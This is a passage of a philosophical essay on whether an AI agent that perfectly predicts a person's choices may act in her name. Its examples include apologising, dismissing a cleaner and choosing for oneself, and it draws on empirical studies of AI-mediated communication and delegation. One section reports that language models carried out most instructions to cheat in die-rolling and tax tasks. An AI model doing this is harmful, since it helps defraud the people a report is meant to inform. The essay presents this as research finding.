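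But a perfect predictive model doesn't guarantee this endorsement. The unwilling addict would buy the drug, so an agent that follows a perfect model of him would buy it too, and on Frankfurt's view that purchase goes against what he really wants. To secure his endorsement, the agent would have to aim at V(*s*), the choice that fits his values.

Frankfurt was also asking which of the desires that move a person to act are her own, but Maria isn't acting when the agent accepts the job. On his view, she can still make the job her own later by committing to it. That may be enough for something that lasts for years, but it helps less with an act that is over before she hears of it.

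Another reply denies step 3 by treating the model as part of Maria's own mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They say that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. If Maria consults her model as constantly and trusts it as readily as Otto does his notebook, perhaps its choosing is also hers.

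But Otto still decides to go to the museum. He takes the address from his notebook and acts on it, whereas an agent that predicts Maria's choice and carries it out bypasses her thinking. Feeding her the predictions directly would not be enough, because she would then be like Moran's self-telepath, who learns what she will choose without choosing it. The reply is more convincing for a device that replaced damaged brain tissue and took part in her deliberation, so that new reasons changed what it did and she could stop it. Such a device might well be part of her, but because of how it was connected to the rest of her rather than because of its accuracy, which a table of correct answers on a server could match.

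The remaining reply appeals to ordinary practice. Presidents deliver speeches that other people wrote, and secretaries answer letters in their employers' names, and hardly anyone feels cheated. But a president makes the speech's claims his own by reading and delivering it, much as a person might confirm an agent's draft. A secretary who replies without showing anyone the letter is a closer parallel to an agent that predicts and acts. We accept this because nobody minds who makes routine decisions such as confirming a meeting.

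People do mind in other cases. In December 2004 it emerged that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, had been using a machine to sign condolence letters to the families of soldiers killed in action. Rumsfeld replied that he had written and approved the letters, and promised to sign each one himself from then on. Some relatives were hurt even though he had done more of the work than many people do when they send a printed card. So delegating letters supports step 5 at least as much as it undermines it. Whether someone may leave a letter to a secretary depends largely on what the recipient is entitled to expect.

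### Maria's apology to her brother

Suppose Maria told an aunt about her brother's divorce before he had told anyone. The model predicts that she would apologise if someone raised it with her, so the agent writes to him in her name: "I'm sorry I told Aunt Rosa. It was your news." He is touched and phones to thank her, but she doesn't know what he is talking about.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways in which an act done with words can go wrong. The act may not take place at all, as when someone with no right to name a ship smashes the bottle against it and the ship remains unnamed. Or it may take place but be defective, as when someone makes a promise she doesn't mean to keep. An insincere apology is usually a failure of the second kind. The agent's message looks more like the first kind, because Maria hasn't thought about the matter and so isn't pretending to be sorry.

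Hieronymi's 2001 account of forgiveness helps to explain what Maria's brother is missing. A wrong that nobody has taken back stands as a claim that the victim may be treated that way. The wrongdoer made the claim by what she did and withdraws it by apologising. A third party can condemn the claim but can't withdraw it for her. On this account, the brother needs Maria to change her mind about what she did, or at least to disown it, but the agent has established only that she would.

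A defender of the agent can answer that the message is excellent evidence of how Maria would respond. People often apologise insincerely, and a perfect agent apologises only when Maria would. Szanton (2025) cites research in which people judged apologies more sincere when the wrongdoer gave something up to make them, presumably because such apologies are harder to fake. Maria's brother wouldn't need that reassurance if he knew the model was perfect.

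The prediction, though, is that she would apologise *if asked*, and her brother may well care whether she would have thought of it without anyone asking. A perfect model can predict that too. If she would have noticed on Thursday that she owed him an apology, the agent need only wait until then. If she would never have noticed, a message that seems to come from her unprompted gives him a false idea of her. The agent might sometimes have a good reason to hurry, for instance if her brother were gravely ill, but then it could tell her so.

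An entirely honest message from the agent would read, "Maria would apologise to you for this." Moran discusses a remark of Wittgenstein's that shows why this fails as an apology. A guest who heard "I believe I hope you'll come" instead of "I hope you'll come" would feel less than welcome, even if the host added that he was quite certain he hoped it. The guest wants the host to express the hope to him, and a report of the host's state of mind doesn't do that, however well-founded it is. Maria's brother is in a similar position, except that his report comes from someone other than Maria.

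Maria can still put things right. When he phones, she can say that she was wrong to tell their aunt and that she is sorry. That would be her own apology, and the earlier message would have given her the chance to make it.

### Forgiveness, condolences, promises and gifts

Suppose her brother has an agent too, and it predicts that he would forgive her. The two agents exchange an apology and a pardon while both siblings are asleep. When they wake, he is still angry and she still doesn't know it. Both predictions may be correct, and the siblings may reconcile by lunchtime, but the agents' messages haven't reconciled them.

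Condolences fail in a similar way. An agent that reads the news before Maria does could write to a friend whose father has died, telling her how sad Maria was to hear it. But Maria can't be sad about a death she doesn't know of. The message may comfort the friend, but she would wrongly believe that Maria had been thinking of her.

Some promises are easier to delegate. If Maria has authorised her agent to settle small family debts, and it promises her brother half of a plumber's bill, she owes him the money. Her prior authorisation makes the promise binding, and authorship hardly matters because he only wants to be paid. A promise to take in their mother when she can no longer live alone is harder to delegate, because he is relying on Maria's resolve to see it through. Even if she would have made this promise herself, that doesn't show that she would keep one made for her. A vow depends almost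 entirely on such resolve, so a vow made by an agent would be close to empty, even where the law allows proxies at weddings.

A gift is an intermediate case. If the agent, with Maria's authorization, spends her money on a scarf for her brother, he owns the scarf, and it is the one she would have picked. Scanlon uses presents as an example of choices people want to make themselves because of what the choice expresses. Her brother will probably assume that she spent some time thinking about what he would like. An agent that renewed the family's standing order for flowers wouldn't mislead anyone in this way, because nobody assumes that a standing order involves much thought.

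### Drafting the words and deciding to send them

Maria could also decide that she owes her brother an apology and ask the agent to help her with the wording. On the account so far, she is still the author of the apology, because she has acknowledged the wrong and chosen to say so. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of how people use AI in romantic messages, found that many users defended themselves in a similar way, arguing that sincerity depended on authentic feeling rather than authentic phrasing. Some of their partners took the help as proof that the sender wanted to get the message right, while others felt that the sender had handed off something they should have said themselves.

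Wording an apology and deciding what to apologize for are harder to separate than those users suggest. "I'm sorry if you were upset" and "I'm sorry I told Aunt Rosa" are apologies for different things, and the second admits much more. If Maria knows only that her brother is annoyed, and the agent's draft identifies what she did, the agent has worked out what she should apologize for as well as how to say it. She can still make the apology hers by reading the draft, seeing that it is right and meaning it. If she approves it unread, she has decided to send an apology without deciding what she is sorry for.

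In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur uses a birthday greeting to examine the steps that come before a final decision. A friend called Ann is delighted to hear from him until he explains that his AI agent told him to write. A calendar entry would have served the same purpose without offending her, and he wonders whether she would have forgiven "my agent reminded me". He argues that whoever handles the earlier steps limits what is left to decide. This is true, but he could still have ignored the reminder. If the agent had sent the greeting itself, he would have learned about it from Ann's reply.

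### How people receive messages written with AI

Several experiments have tested how people react when they learn that AI helped write a personal message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John and receiving a message from him. Half saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it. In the larger of two studies, 280 people rated John's warmth on a scale from 1 to 7.

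| Message from John | Warmth, no label | Warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The fall for the apology is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The small rises for boasting and blaming could easily be chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the AI label makes a message weaker evidence of John's character, because a general dislike of AI should have made him seem colder whatever he wrote.

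Their smaller study, with 119 people, measured this directly. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did, and the researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. Participants in the larger study mostly supposed that John had used AI because he had trouble finding the words. Only 9 of 145 coded explanations cited a lack of regard for the other person.

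*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested a more extreme case. Its 647 American participants read one of four emails, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or a job application, and rated the sender on ten traits. People who learned that the sender had generated the whole message with AI and changed nothing rated him 1.69 standard deviations lower than people who learned that he had written every word. A third group, told nothing about authorship, rated him practically the same as those who knew he had written the message himself (a difference of 0.07). Another group was told that the message might or might not be AI-generated, and their ratings implied only about a 19% chance that it was. Yet 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit a message to somebody in the previous two weeks.

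Molnar reports the same pattern in The Conversation, across two experiments with more than 1,300 people. The messages included an emailed apology. Participants who often used AI were no more suspicious than the rest.

People seem to react more strongly to the use of AI for personal messages than for other tasks. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) asked British participants about people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code to marriage proposals. The research comprised six studies and nearly 4,000 people, and the harshest judgments concerned personal or emotional tasks, according to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*.

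The amount of help also matters. Glikson and Asscher's *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* reports three earlier studies of an apology between colleagues. According to Zhu and Molnar's summary, participants found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but much of the effect went away if the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar.

Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took a kinder view and saw another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One woman nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All the interviewees had used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them lenient. But the mother had also gone looking for help because she wanted to be closer to her daughter, which the senders in the experiments had not visibly done.

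In all these studies the sender had decided to write, and AI helped with what to say. None of them tested an agent that decides to apologise on its own. Given how badly people react to AI help with the wording, they would probably react worse if AI had also made the decision to apologise, but that is an inference.

The experiments also measure what people think of the sender, not whether an apology has taken place. Someone who thinks disappointment is the only harm can point to Zhu and Molnar's uninformed group, who were content, and argue that Maria's brother loses nothing until he finds out. But most people would not want a friend who only pretended to be fond of them, even if they never discovered it. The brother's contentment depends on a false belief about Maria, and the experiments can't show whether having that belief is enough.

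A perfect model would also change what the label "AI-assisted" means. If people mark John down because an AI-assisted apology is weak evidence of his warmth, they should mind much less once they know that the agent apologises only when he would. An experiment could test this by telling participants that the agent is never wrong. If they still rated John lower, they would presumably be objecting to something other than weak evidence. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) gives some slight support for this possibility. It compared creative work that people had made with and without AI. The AI-assisted work seemed to them less authentic and less full of love, even after the researchers adjusted for the effort each piece had taken, whereas the difference in quality disappeared with that adjustment. However, these were mostly judgments about creating something, and a person who receives a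 gift may see it differently.

### When the person has to be there

In 2024 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a principle for the use of digital duplicates, which are partly autonomous copies of real people. Fenwick and Jurcys base their own legal proposals on it. Under this principle, using a duplicate is permissible if the person copied has given informed consent, the use does at least some good, the people who deal with the duplicate know what it is, someone has taken suitable steps against harm, and the situation doesn't call for the real person's presence. Danaher and Nyholm illustrate the last condition with a man who is too busy to talk to his wife in the evening and has his duplicate chat with her instead. She wants someone to hear about her day, and she wants that person to be her husband.

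Maria's apology could easily meet the first two conditions. The third requires the agent to tell her brother that it, not Maria, is writing, which is the disclosure that lowered people's opinion of the sender in the experiments. The agent could earn her full credit only by breaking this condition. The fifth seems to exclude the apology outright without giving a reason, and the account of withdrawing a wrong could supply one. Danaher and Nyholm intend their conditions to be jointly sufficient. A use that fails one may still be permissible, so the principle can't prove that the agent's apology would be wrong.

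They also concede that customs about presence vary and may change. Families in ancient Rome paid mourners to weep at funerals, and some families in Taiwan still do, as a mark of respect. People might one day accept a note from an agent as readily as they now accept a printed card. But a family that hires mourners knows that someone has died and has decided to honour him, and a person who sends a printed card has at least bought it. If custom let agents apologise unasked, a person would not need to know about the apology, decide to make it or do anything to send it. Siblings who grew up with this custom might enjoy such messages, but they would still need some other way to tell each other that they were sorry.

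## Moral responsibility for what the model decides

When Maria's agent apologises for her, the worst it can do is mislead her brother. Other decisions cause somebody to lose money or work, and then people want to know whom to blame.

Suppose Elena has cleaned for Maria every Friday for eight years. Maria lets her agent manage the household budget. When the heating bill doubles, the agent saves money by writing to Elena in Maria's name to end the arrangement with a week's notice. The model correctly predicted that Maria would have done this if asked, but Maria never considered it. The next day, Elena phones Maria to ask why.

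### Character, reasons and blame

Philosophers use "responsible" for at least three relations between a person and an act. An act is *attributable* to Maria if it reflects her character or values. She is *answerable* for it if people can fairly ask her for her reasons. She is *accountable* for it if others may blame her or make her pay for the damage. David Shoemaker separated the three in 2011, building on Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. One of these relations can hold without another. For example, parents may have to pay for a window that their son broke, though breaking it doesn't reflect their character or values.

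Attributability seems the least affected of the three when a perfect model decides. Angela Smith argued in 2005 that a person can be responsible for things she never chose, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday, because they show how much she cares. Maria's readiness to drop Elena is likewise a fact about Maria, and the model's output is excellent evidence of it.

Being ready to do something is different from doing it. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because an experimenter told them to. Many people who never entered his laboratory would presumably have done the same, and nobody treats them as torturers. But Michael Zimmerman argued in 2002 that someone who would freely have committed a crime, given the opportunity, is as blameworthy as someone who committed it, even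 though there is nothing she is to blame *for*. On that view, Maria is as blameworthy as if she had dismissed Elena herself. But she would be equally blameworthy if she had no agent and the heating bill had never gone up, so Zimmerman's view doesn't make the agent's act hers.

Elena's phone call is mainly about answerability. Maria can explain why she gave the agent her budget, but not why she decided that Elena had to go, because she didn't decide it. Accountability is easier to preserve. Elena can blame Maria for leaving such a decision to software, and Maria may owe her longer notice, because the law often holds people liable for what they delegate.

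### Decisions that need someone to answer for them

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik distinguishes six senses of "responsible" and asks in which of them a computer could be responsible for a decision. He accepts that people can reasonably defer to a computer with more knowledge than they have, but he thinks they can't reasonably give up what he calls background-oversight responsibility. On his view, they must check from time to time that the computer is doing what they authorised, and be prepared to withdraw its authority.

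Maria would never find an error in a perfect model of herself, but she might dislike what it revealed about her. Reading through the month's decisions, she could discover that she is the sort of person who ends an eight-year arrangement with a message, and decide to change. Kuflik's oversight is therefore still of some use even when the model is perfect, although a monthly review would come too late to help Elena.

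Kuflik also thinks that some tasks are unsuitable for anyone but oneself, however reliable the substitute. His examples are choosing a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. Neither is much like dismissing a cleaner, which people delegate to managers all the time. The case for keeping that decision with Maria has to start from what Elena is entitled to:

1. If a decision seriously affects Elena, she is entitled to ask for the reasons for it.
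2. The reasons for a decision are the considerations on which somebody made it.
3. When the agent predicts and acts, Maria doesn't make the decision on any consideration, and the model may have no reasons at all.
4. So nobody can give Elena what she is entitled to.
5. So someone who can answer for the decision, here Maria, should have made it.

Scott Robbins, who wrote his doctoral thesis on machine learning in counterterrorism, has argued that nobody should delegate to AI a decision that requires an explanation, such as a police officer's decision to shoot a man or an office's decision to accuse someone of fraud. The Delft university magazine Delta interviewed him soon after the Dutch government fell over its child benefit scandal.

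In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins (2025) argues that what we should delegate to machines depends on the kind of output, and that machines shouldn't make evaluations. Calling a job candidate good is an evaluation, while counting her years of experience is not. He gives four reasons. People can't measure how well an evaluating machine works, machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires, they could change our values, and current AI can't supply the considerations people use to judge whether an evaluation is sound.

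The first reason doesn't apply to a perfect predictive model, because what Maria would choose is the standard for its output. Its defender can also rightly say that the model only describes what Maria would do, which is let Elena go, and doesn't evaluate whether she should. But when the agent acts on that description, Elena loses her work without anyone having judged that she should. Robbins's fourth reason applies here, because the fact that Maria would do something doesn't count in favour of doing it.

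A better objection to the argument is that people sometimes accept an outcome that nobody had a reason to choose. If a popular school allocates its places by lottery, a mother who asks why her son didn't get a place will learn only that he lost the draw. She may accept this because the school can explain why it holds a lottery, and part of the explanation is that her son had the same chance as everyone else. Maria can also explain that she uses an agent because it saves her time and does what she would do, but those are advantages for Maria and give Elena no reason to accept the result.

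### The responsibility gap

If Maria can't give reasons for the decision and it makes no sense to blame a program, perhaps nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers and users can't predict what they will do, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible, and the machines can't bear responsibility. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and concluded that we couldn't fairly blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine.

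The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes two main responses from philosophers. Some reconsider whether a computer could be a moral agent, and others revise the idea of responsibility. Maria's case may not need either, because a gap of Matthias's kind depends on a machine doing things its user couldn't foresee. Sparrow's officer may not have wanted to kill surrendering men, whereas Maria's agent does only what she would do. She chose to use it, she can switch it off, and she can usually predict what it will do about Elena by asking herself what she would do.

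This works less well in unfamiliar situations. Before his experiments, Milgram asked psychiatrists how people would behave, and they expected about one person in a thousand to continue to the highest shock. If agents had taken their owners' places in the laboratory, many owners could have said sincerely that they had no idea their agents would do this. But they would have been just as surprised at themselves, and "I never thought I would do that" is a poor excuse for something one has done. It is a somewhat better excuse for Maria because she wasn't there, whereas a person who acts herself can see what she is doing and stop halfway. Even so, Elena has someone to blame, but no one who had a reason for the decision.

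### Taking responsibility in advance

Maria could try to supply what is missing by announcing, when she installs the agent, that she will answer for everything it does. Employers do something like this. If a cook puts nuts in a dish that a guest ordered without them, the restaurant's owner apologises and pays, and nobody thinks her apology is empty just because she didn't cook the dish. In a 2012 article, Enoch argued that taking responsibility can itself have moral effects, much as promising does. A parent who takes responsibility for a child's rudeness makes it her job to explain and make amends, even if she did nothing wrong herself.

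Such an undertaking would help Elena considerably. Maria would owe her an apology and compensation, and couldn't avoid either by blaming the software. The apology might be awkward, though, because Maria would have dismissed Elena too, whereas a restaurant owner can truthfully say that she would never have used nuts. Unless the phone call changes Maria's mind, she can be sorry about the message and the short notice but hardly about the decision.

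The comparison is weakest on reasons. The restaurant owner can ask the cook what happened, and he can tell her that he misread the order, so the guest gets an explanation that comes from the person who made the decision. Maria's agent may rely only on a table of situations and answers, in which case she could accept the duty to explain its decision and still have no reasons to give. She can also accept the consequences in advance, as with any prior authorisation, but Elena hasn't agreed to have a model decide about her.

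A defender of delegation can reply that Elena is no worse off. If the model is perfect, this is hard to deny, because Maria would have taken exactly as much care as the model predicted and sent Elena the same message on the same day. Elena's only remaining complaint is that nobody thought about her at all. A person who has lost eight years' work can reasonably mind that, just as a job applicant can mind that nobody read her letter before rejecting it.

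### Reasons supplied afterwards

Maria could ask the agent to work out what her reasons would have been. Giving someone your reasons is also a choice, so a perfect model must predict that correctly too. Suppose the agent predicts that if Maria had ended the arrangement herself, she would have told Elena that the heating bill had doubled and that she had felt uneasy about the expense for a year. Maria reads this out over the phone.

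People's explanations of their own choices are often reconstructions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and they talked about things such as the quality of the knit. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and then sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen a face that they had rejected. If explanations like these count as giving one's reasons, a perfect model's explanation seems to count as giving hers, even though she has just learned it from a program.

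When people give reasons, they guess at what caused their behaviour, but they also commit themselves to the considerations they mention. If Maria says that she let Elena go because of the heating bill, and Elena replies that the energy company has admitted charging the whole street twice, Maria has to reconsider or find another reason. Maria can adopt the model's reasons in this sense. She can then honestly tell Elena that the heating bill is why she isn't taking her back, and Elena can argue with her. Maria can therefore become answerable for upholding the decision, although she still isn't the person who made it for those reasons the week before.

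Maria might also be unwilling to adopt the model's reasons as her own. The reason she would have given Elena may differ from the one that would have moved her, and if she would have given a polite reason, the model predicts that one. If she asked for the real reason, she might learn that she had found Elena's conversation tiring, and be ashamed of it. If she had needed to find a reason she could tell Elena, she might have kept Elena on.

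### Experiments on delegation and blame

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which some participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to choose the agents who gave away the least, and none had to order an agent to be mean.

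In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who gets the blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 points each and the other two 1 point each. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group. In a further version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split 40% of the time.

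| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating the choice to another person shifted most of the punishment to that person. It also left first players better off, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Many players apparently realised this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible but only 17% did when it was not.

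A perfect model is more like the die than the second player, because it isn't a person who can be blamed. In the version with the die, first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.64 points. Those who used the die lost fewer, so even a device with no will of its own reduced their blame. But the die's result doesn't depend on the player's wishes, whereas Maria's agent does exactly what she would do. People who understood that might punish her as if she had made the choice herself.

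Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula for responsibility that predicts the punishments better than either the unfairness of the result or the unkindness of each player's intentions does. A player's responsibility is his share in raising the probability of the unfair split above what an observer would have expected at the start. Only people can have a share. If people who delegate are on average as selfish as people who don't, delegating to a perfect model of oneself doesn't change that probability. The first player therefore has no share in raising it, and the model doesn't count, so nobody is responsible when the model chooses the unfair split. This responsibility gap seems wrong, because the first player would have chosen the unfair split himself. The receivers in the die version would probably not have accepted it either, since they punished first players heavily when the die produced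 the unfair split.

Software can offer the same kind of distance. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warned that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how much interface design matters. They randomly assigned 597 American participants to different ways of reporting ten die rolls shown on a screen. Participants earned one cent for every point reported, so someone who cheated could make at most 60 cents.

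Among those who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to tell a program which number to report for each possible roll, and about 75% gave honest instructions. A third group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, and about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second study, 801 people could decide whether to delegate at all. About half did, and their rates of honesty were very similar.

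The stakes were tiny and only one position on the dial counted as honest, so some of the fall to 15% may come from people who moved it without much thought. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the cheating with rules, because participants had to specify each false report. They still cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers had predicted that people would cheat more when they could benefit without spelling out the lie, as the dial allowed.

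Later studies by Köbis and colleagues compared human and machine agents. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating in the die task, and they asked for no more from machines than from humans. But the human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. A human assistant can protect the victim by refusing to pass on a lie that Maria is willing to tell, but a perfect model of Maria adds no second conscience because it reproduces hers.

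Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups who had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. One explanation is that people who commit in advance can't back out when they suspect that others are giving less. People also don't always resent delegation. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when someone had chosen to leave a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random.

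### Which of her choices the model predicts

These experiments make it harder to say what a perfect model of Maria should predict. In situation *s*₁, she has to decide whether to keep Elena and, if not, tell her in person. In situation *s*₂, her agent asks how hard it should try to cut household spending. She might keep Elena in *s*₁ but ask for the largest possible saving in *s*₂, which would lead to Elena losing her job. A perfect model would predict both answers correctly.

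The difference is probably common. In their first study, Köbis and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have been much alike. If 95% of people report honestly for themselves and 15% set the dial to full accuracy, at least 80% must be people who would report honestly themselves but would not set the dial to full accuracy.

These experiments give defenders of delegation an unexpected argument. An agent that predicted what its principal would do in *s*₁ would have reported the die rolls honestly for about 95% of the participants, so it would have cheated far less than the agents set with the dial. Those agents cheated because they did what people were willing to let happen, not what people would have done themselves.

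But people may not want that model. Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose an agent based on its past reports, and participants preferred dishonest agents. Participants in Hamman and colleagues' experiments similarly hired agents who shared little. A firm that trained its agents on the settings users chose and the results they accepted without complaint would end up predicting *s*₂, and its customers might be pleased with those predictions.

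Whether Maria would dismiss Elena may depend on how she is asked, just as her choice between the two jobs did. She might tap "yes" on a notification suggesting a cheaper cleaning arrangement, but keep Elena if she had to phone her. Her reluctance to make the call may be part of her judgement about what she owes Elena, because the prospect of the call may be what makes her remember the eight years. Sometimes, though, such reluctance is only squeamishness, like the patient's fear of needles, and the agent helps by ignoring it, since people do put off necessary decisions because they dread a conversation.

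When a decision will hurt someone else, the agent should choose what Maria would choose if she had to carry it out herself and answer for it. Otherwise she could have the agent do things she would refuse to do in person, and it would still count as a perfect model of her. Maria can't easily check whether her agent is predicting what she would do herself or what she would let it do for her, but she can avoid the problem by making the decision herself.

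## The value of choosing for oneself

Many of Maria's decisions affect nobody else. If her agent picks a colour for her kitchen, nobody will ask for her reasons. The agent will pick the green she would have chosen, and she may have authorised it to do so. If she still has a reason to pick the paint herself, it must be that making a choice oneself has value apart from which option results. Philosophers disagree about how much of this process value there is.

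### Why people want to choose

If an outcome is legitimate because people had a fair chance to choose, they must have reasons to want that chance. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon describes three such reasons and allows that there may be others.

The most obvious reason to choose for oneself is *instrumental*. When Maria orders from a menu, she is more likely to get food she enjoys than if the waiter guesses. This reason depends on how reliable the alternatives are. If she can't read the menu, she may do better to let a friend who knows the food order for her.

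A perfect predictive model is exactly as reliable as Maria, so she doesn't get a better meal by ordering for herself. Letting the model order only saves her a few minutes. Given the menu she can't read, it would pick the same bad dish she would have pointed to.

Choosing for herself would still have a little instrumental value for Maria. While comparing the two jobs, she might visit both offices, find out what other firms pay and make a friend at the firm she turns down. A model may predict where this would lead her, but if the agent accepts a job for her, she won't have learned these things or made the friend.

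The *representational* reason for choosing is that people also want some outcomes to reflect something about themselves. Scanlon wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do these things better. When a perfect model is available, the strength of this reason depends on what the person wants to show. If the model chooses the green for Maria's kitchen, the kitchen still reflects her taste completely. But Scanlon also mentions imagination, skill and the willingness to spend time on something, and the kitchen would not show that she had put any of these into it.

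The remaining reason is *symbolic*. Where people expect competent adults to decide something for themselves, a person who doesn't get to decide it may seem less than competent, to others or to herself. A teenager may feel humiliated if his mother insists on buying his clothes, even if she buys the ones he wanted. BBC radio used to have a programme for disabled listeners called *Does He Take Sugar?*, after the question people ask whoever is pushing the wheelchair, who may well know the answer. A surgeon who questioned Maria's agent while she sat in front of him would insult her in the same way, even if the agent answered accurately.

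Walker argues in *Value of choice* that the symbolic value lies in having the opportunity to choose, whether or not one uses it. In his example, a patient hears about his treatments, says he doesn't know what to do and asks his daughter to decide. Nobody has thereby treated him as incompetent. On this view, the symbolic reason counts against an agent that somebody else imposes on Maria or whose decisions she can't reverse, but it gives her little reason to avoid one she has chosen to use.

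### Weighing a choice against the attention it takes

Let *U* be the value to Maria of the option she would choose, *P* the process value of choosing it herself, and *c* the cost of her attention, including time, effort and worry. If the agent asks her, she gets *U* + *P* − *c*. If it predicts and acts, she gets *U*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

*P* > *c*.

The value of the option does not affect the comparison because a perfect model would have picked the same one. With a fallible model, the agent would also have to count the expected loss from the model's mistakes, *L*, and should ask the person when *P* + *L* > *c*.

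The figures in this table are purely illustrative and put the cost of an hour of Maria's attention at $30.

| | Phone plan | Job offers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention if the agent asks | 30 minutes, $15 | 20 hours, $600 |
| Process value of choosing | $1 | $3,000 |
| **Net gain from asking** | **−$14** | **+$2,400** |
| Attention if the agent requests confirmation | 2 minutes, $1 | 1 hour, $30 |
| Process value of confirming | $0.50 | $300 |
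| **Net gain from confirming** | **−$0.50** | **+$270** |

On these figures, the agent should renew the phone plan without asking Maria, but should ask her about the jobs. Even a quarter of the assumed process value would exceed the $600 cost of asking about the jobs. But this result still requires *P* to be large, and the formula takes *P* as given. Someone who would pay nothing to choose between the jobs herself could set *P* at zero without making an arithmetic error.

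The two sides of the comparison are also harder to separate than they look in the table. If Maria enjoys planning holidays, her evenings with the guidebook belong under *P*. If she dreads decisions, *P* may be negative even without counting her time.

Treating each decision separately can mislead too. Confirming one decision might take only two minutes, but confirming forty a day would take eighty. But Maria might also lose almost nothing by handing over any one small decision and a good deal by handing over all of them.

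### Mill on using one's faculties

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people use perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. A man who lets the world choose his plan of life, he says, needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill admits that such a man might still end up on a good path, but asks what he would be worth as a human being. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, try legal cases and say prayers, and thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

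Mill was attacking custom, which pushes everyone towards the same life, and a perfect model of Maria would not make her more like her neighbours. But his point that faculties improve only with use still applies to her. Suppose the agent handles all her contracts for ten years and she forgets how to read one. The model has to predict what she would choose now, so it would start to overlook the clauses she would overlook. Practice therefore has instrumental value even with perfect prediction, because the choices Maria makes today affect how good her later choices are, whether she or the agent makes them.

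This argument supports making some decisions oneself for practice, but it rarely shows that any particular decision has to be one of them. Maria could probably maintain her judgement by making a few dozen real decisions a month, and the choice of phone plan need not be among them. The argument is stronger for a sixteen-year-old who has never dealt with a landlord or turned down an offer, because she still has to develop the judgement that Maria already has.

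### Raz on deciding for oneself and deciding correctly

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that a person should normally follow someone else's directives instead of her own judgement if she would then do better at what she already has reason to do. For example, a patient who follows a pharmacist's instructions about doses will do better than one who works them out herself. A further requirement, which Raz later called the *independence condition*, is that deciding correctly must be more important in the matter than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with an excellent record might pick better husbands than most women pick for themselves, but many women would still refuse to let her decide.

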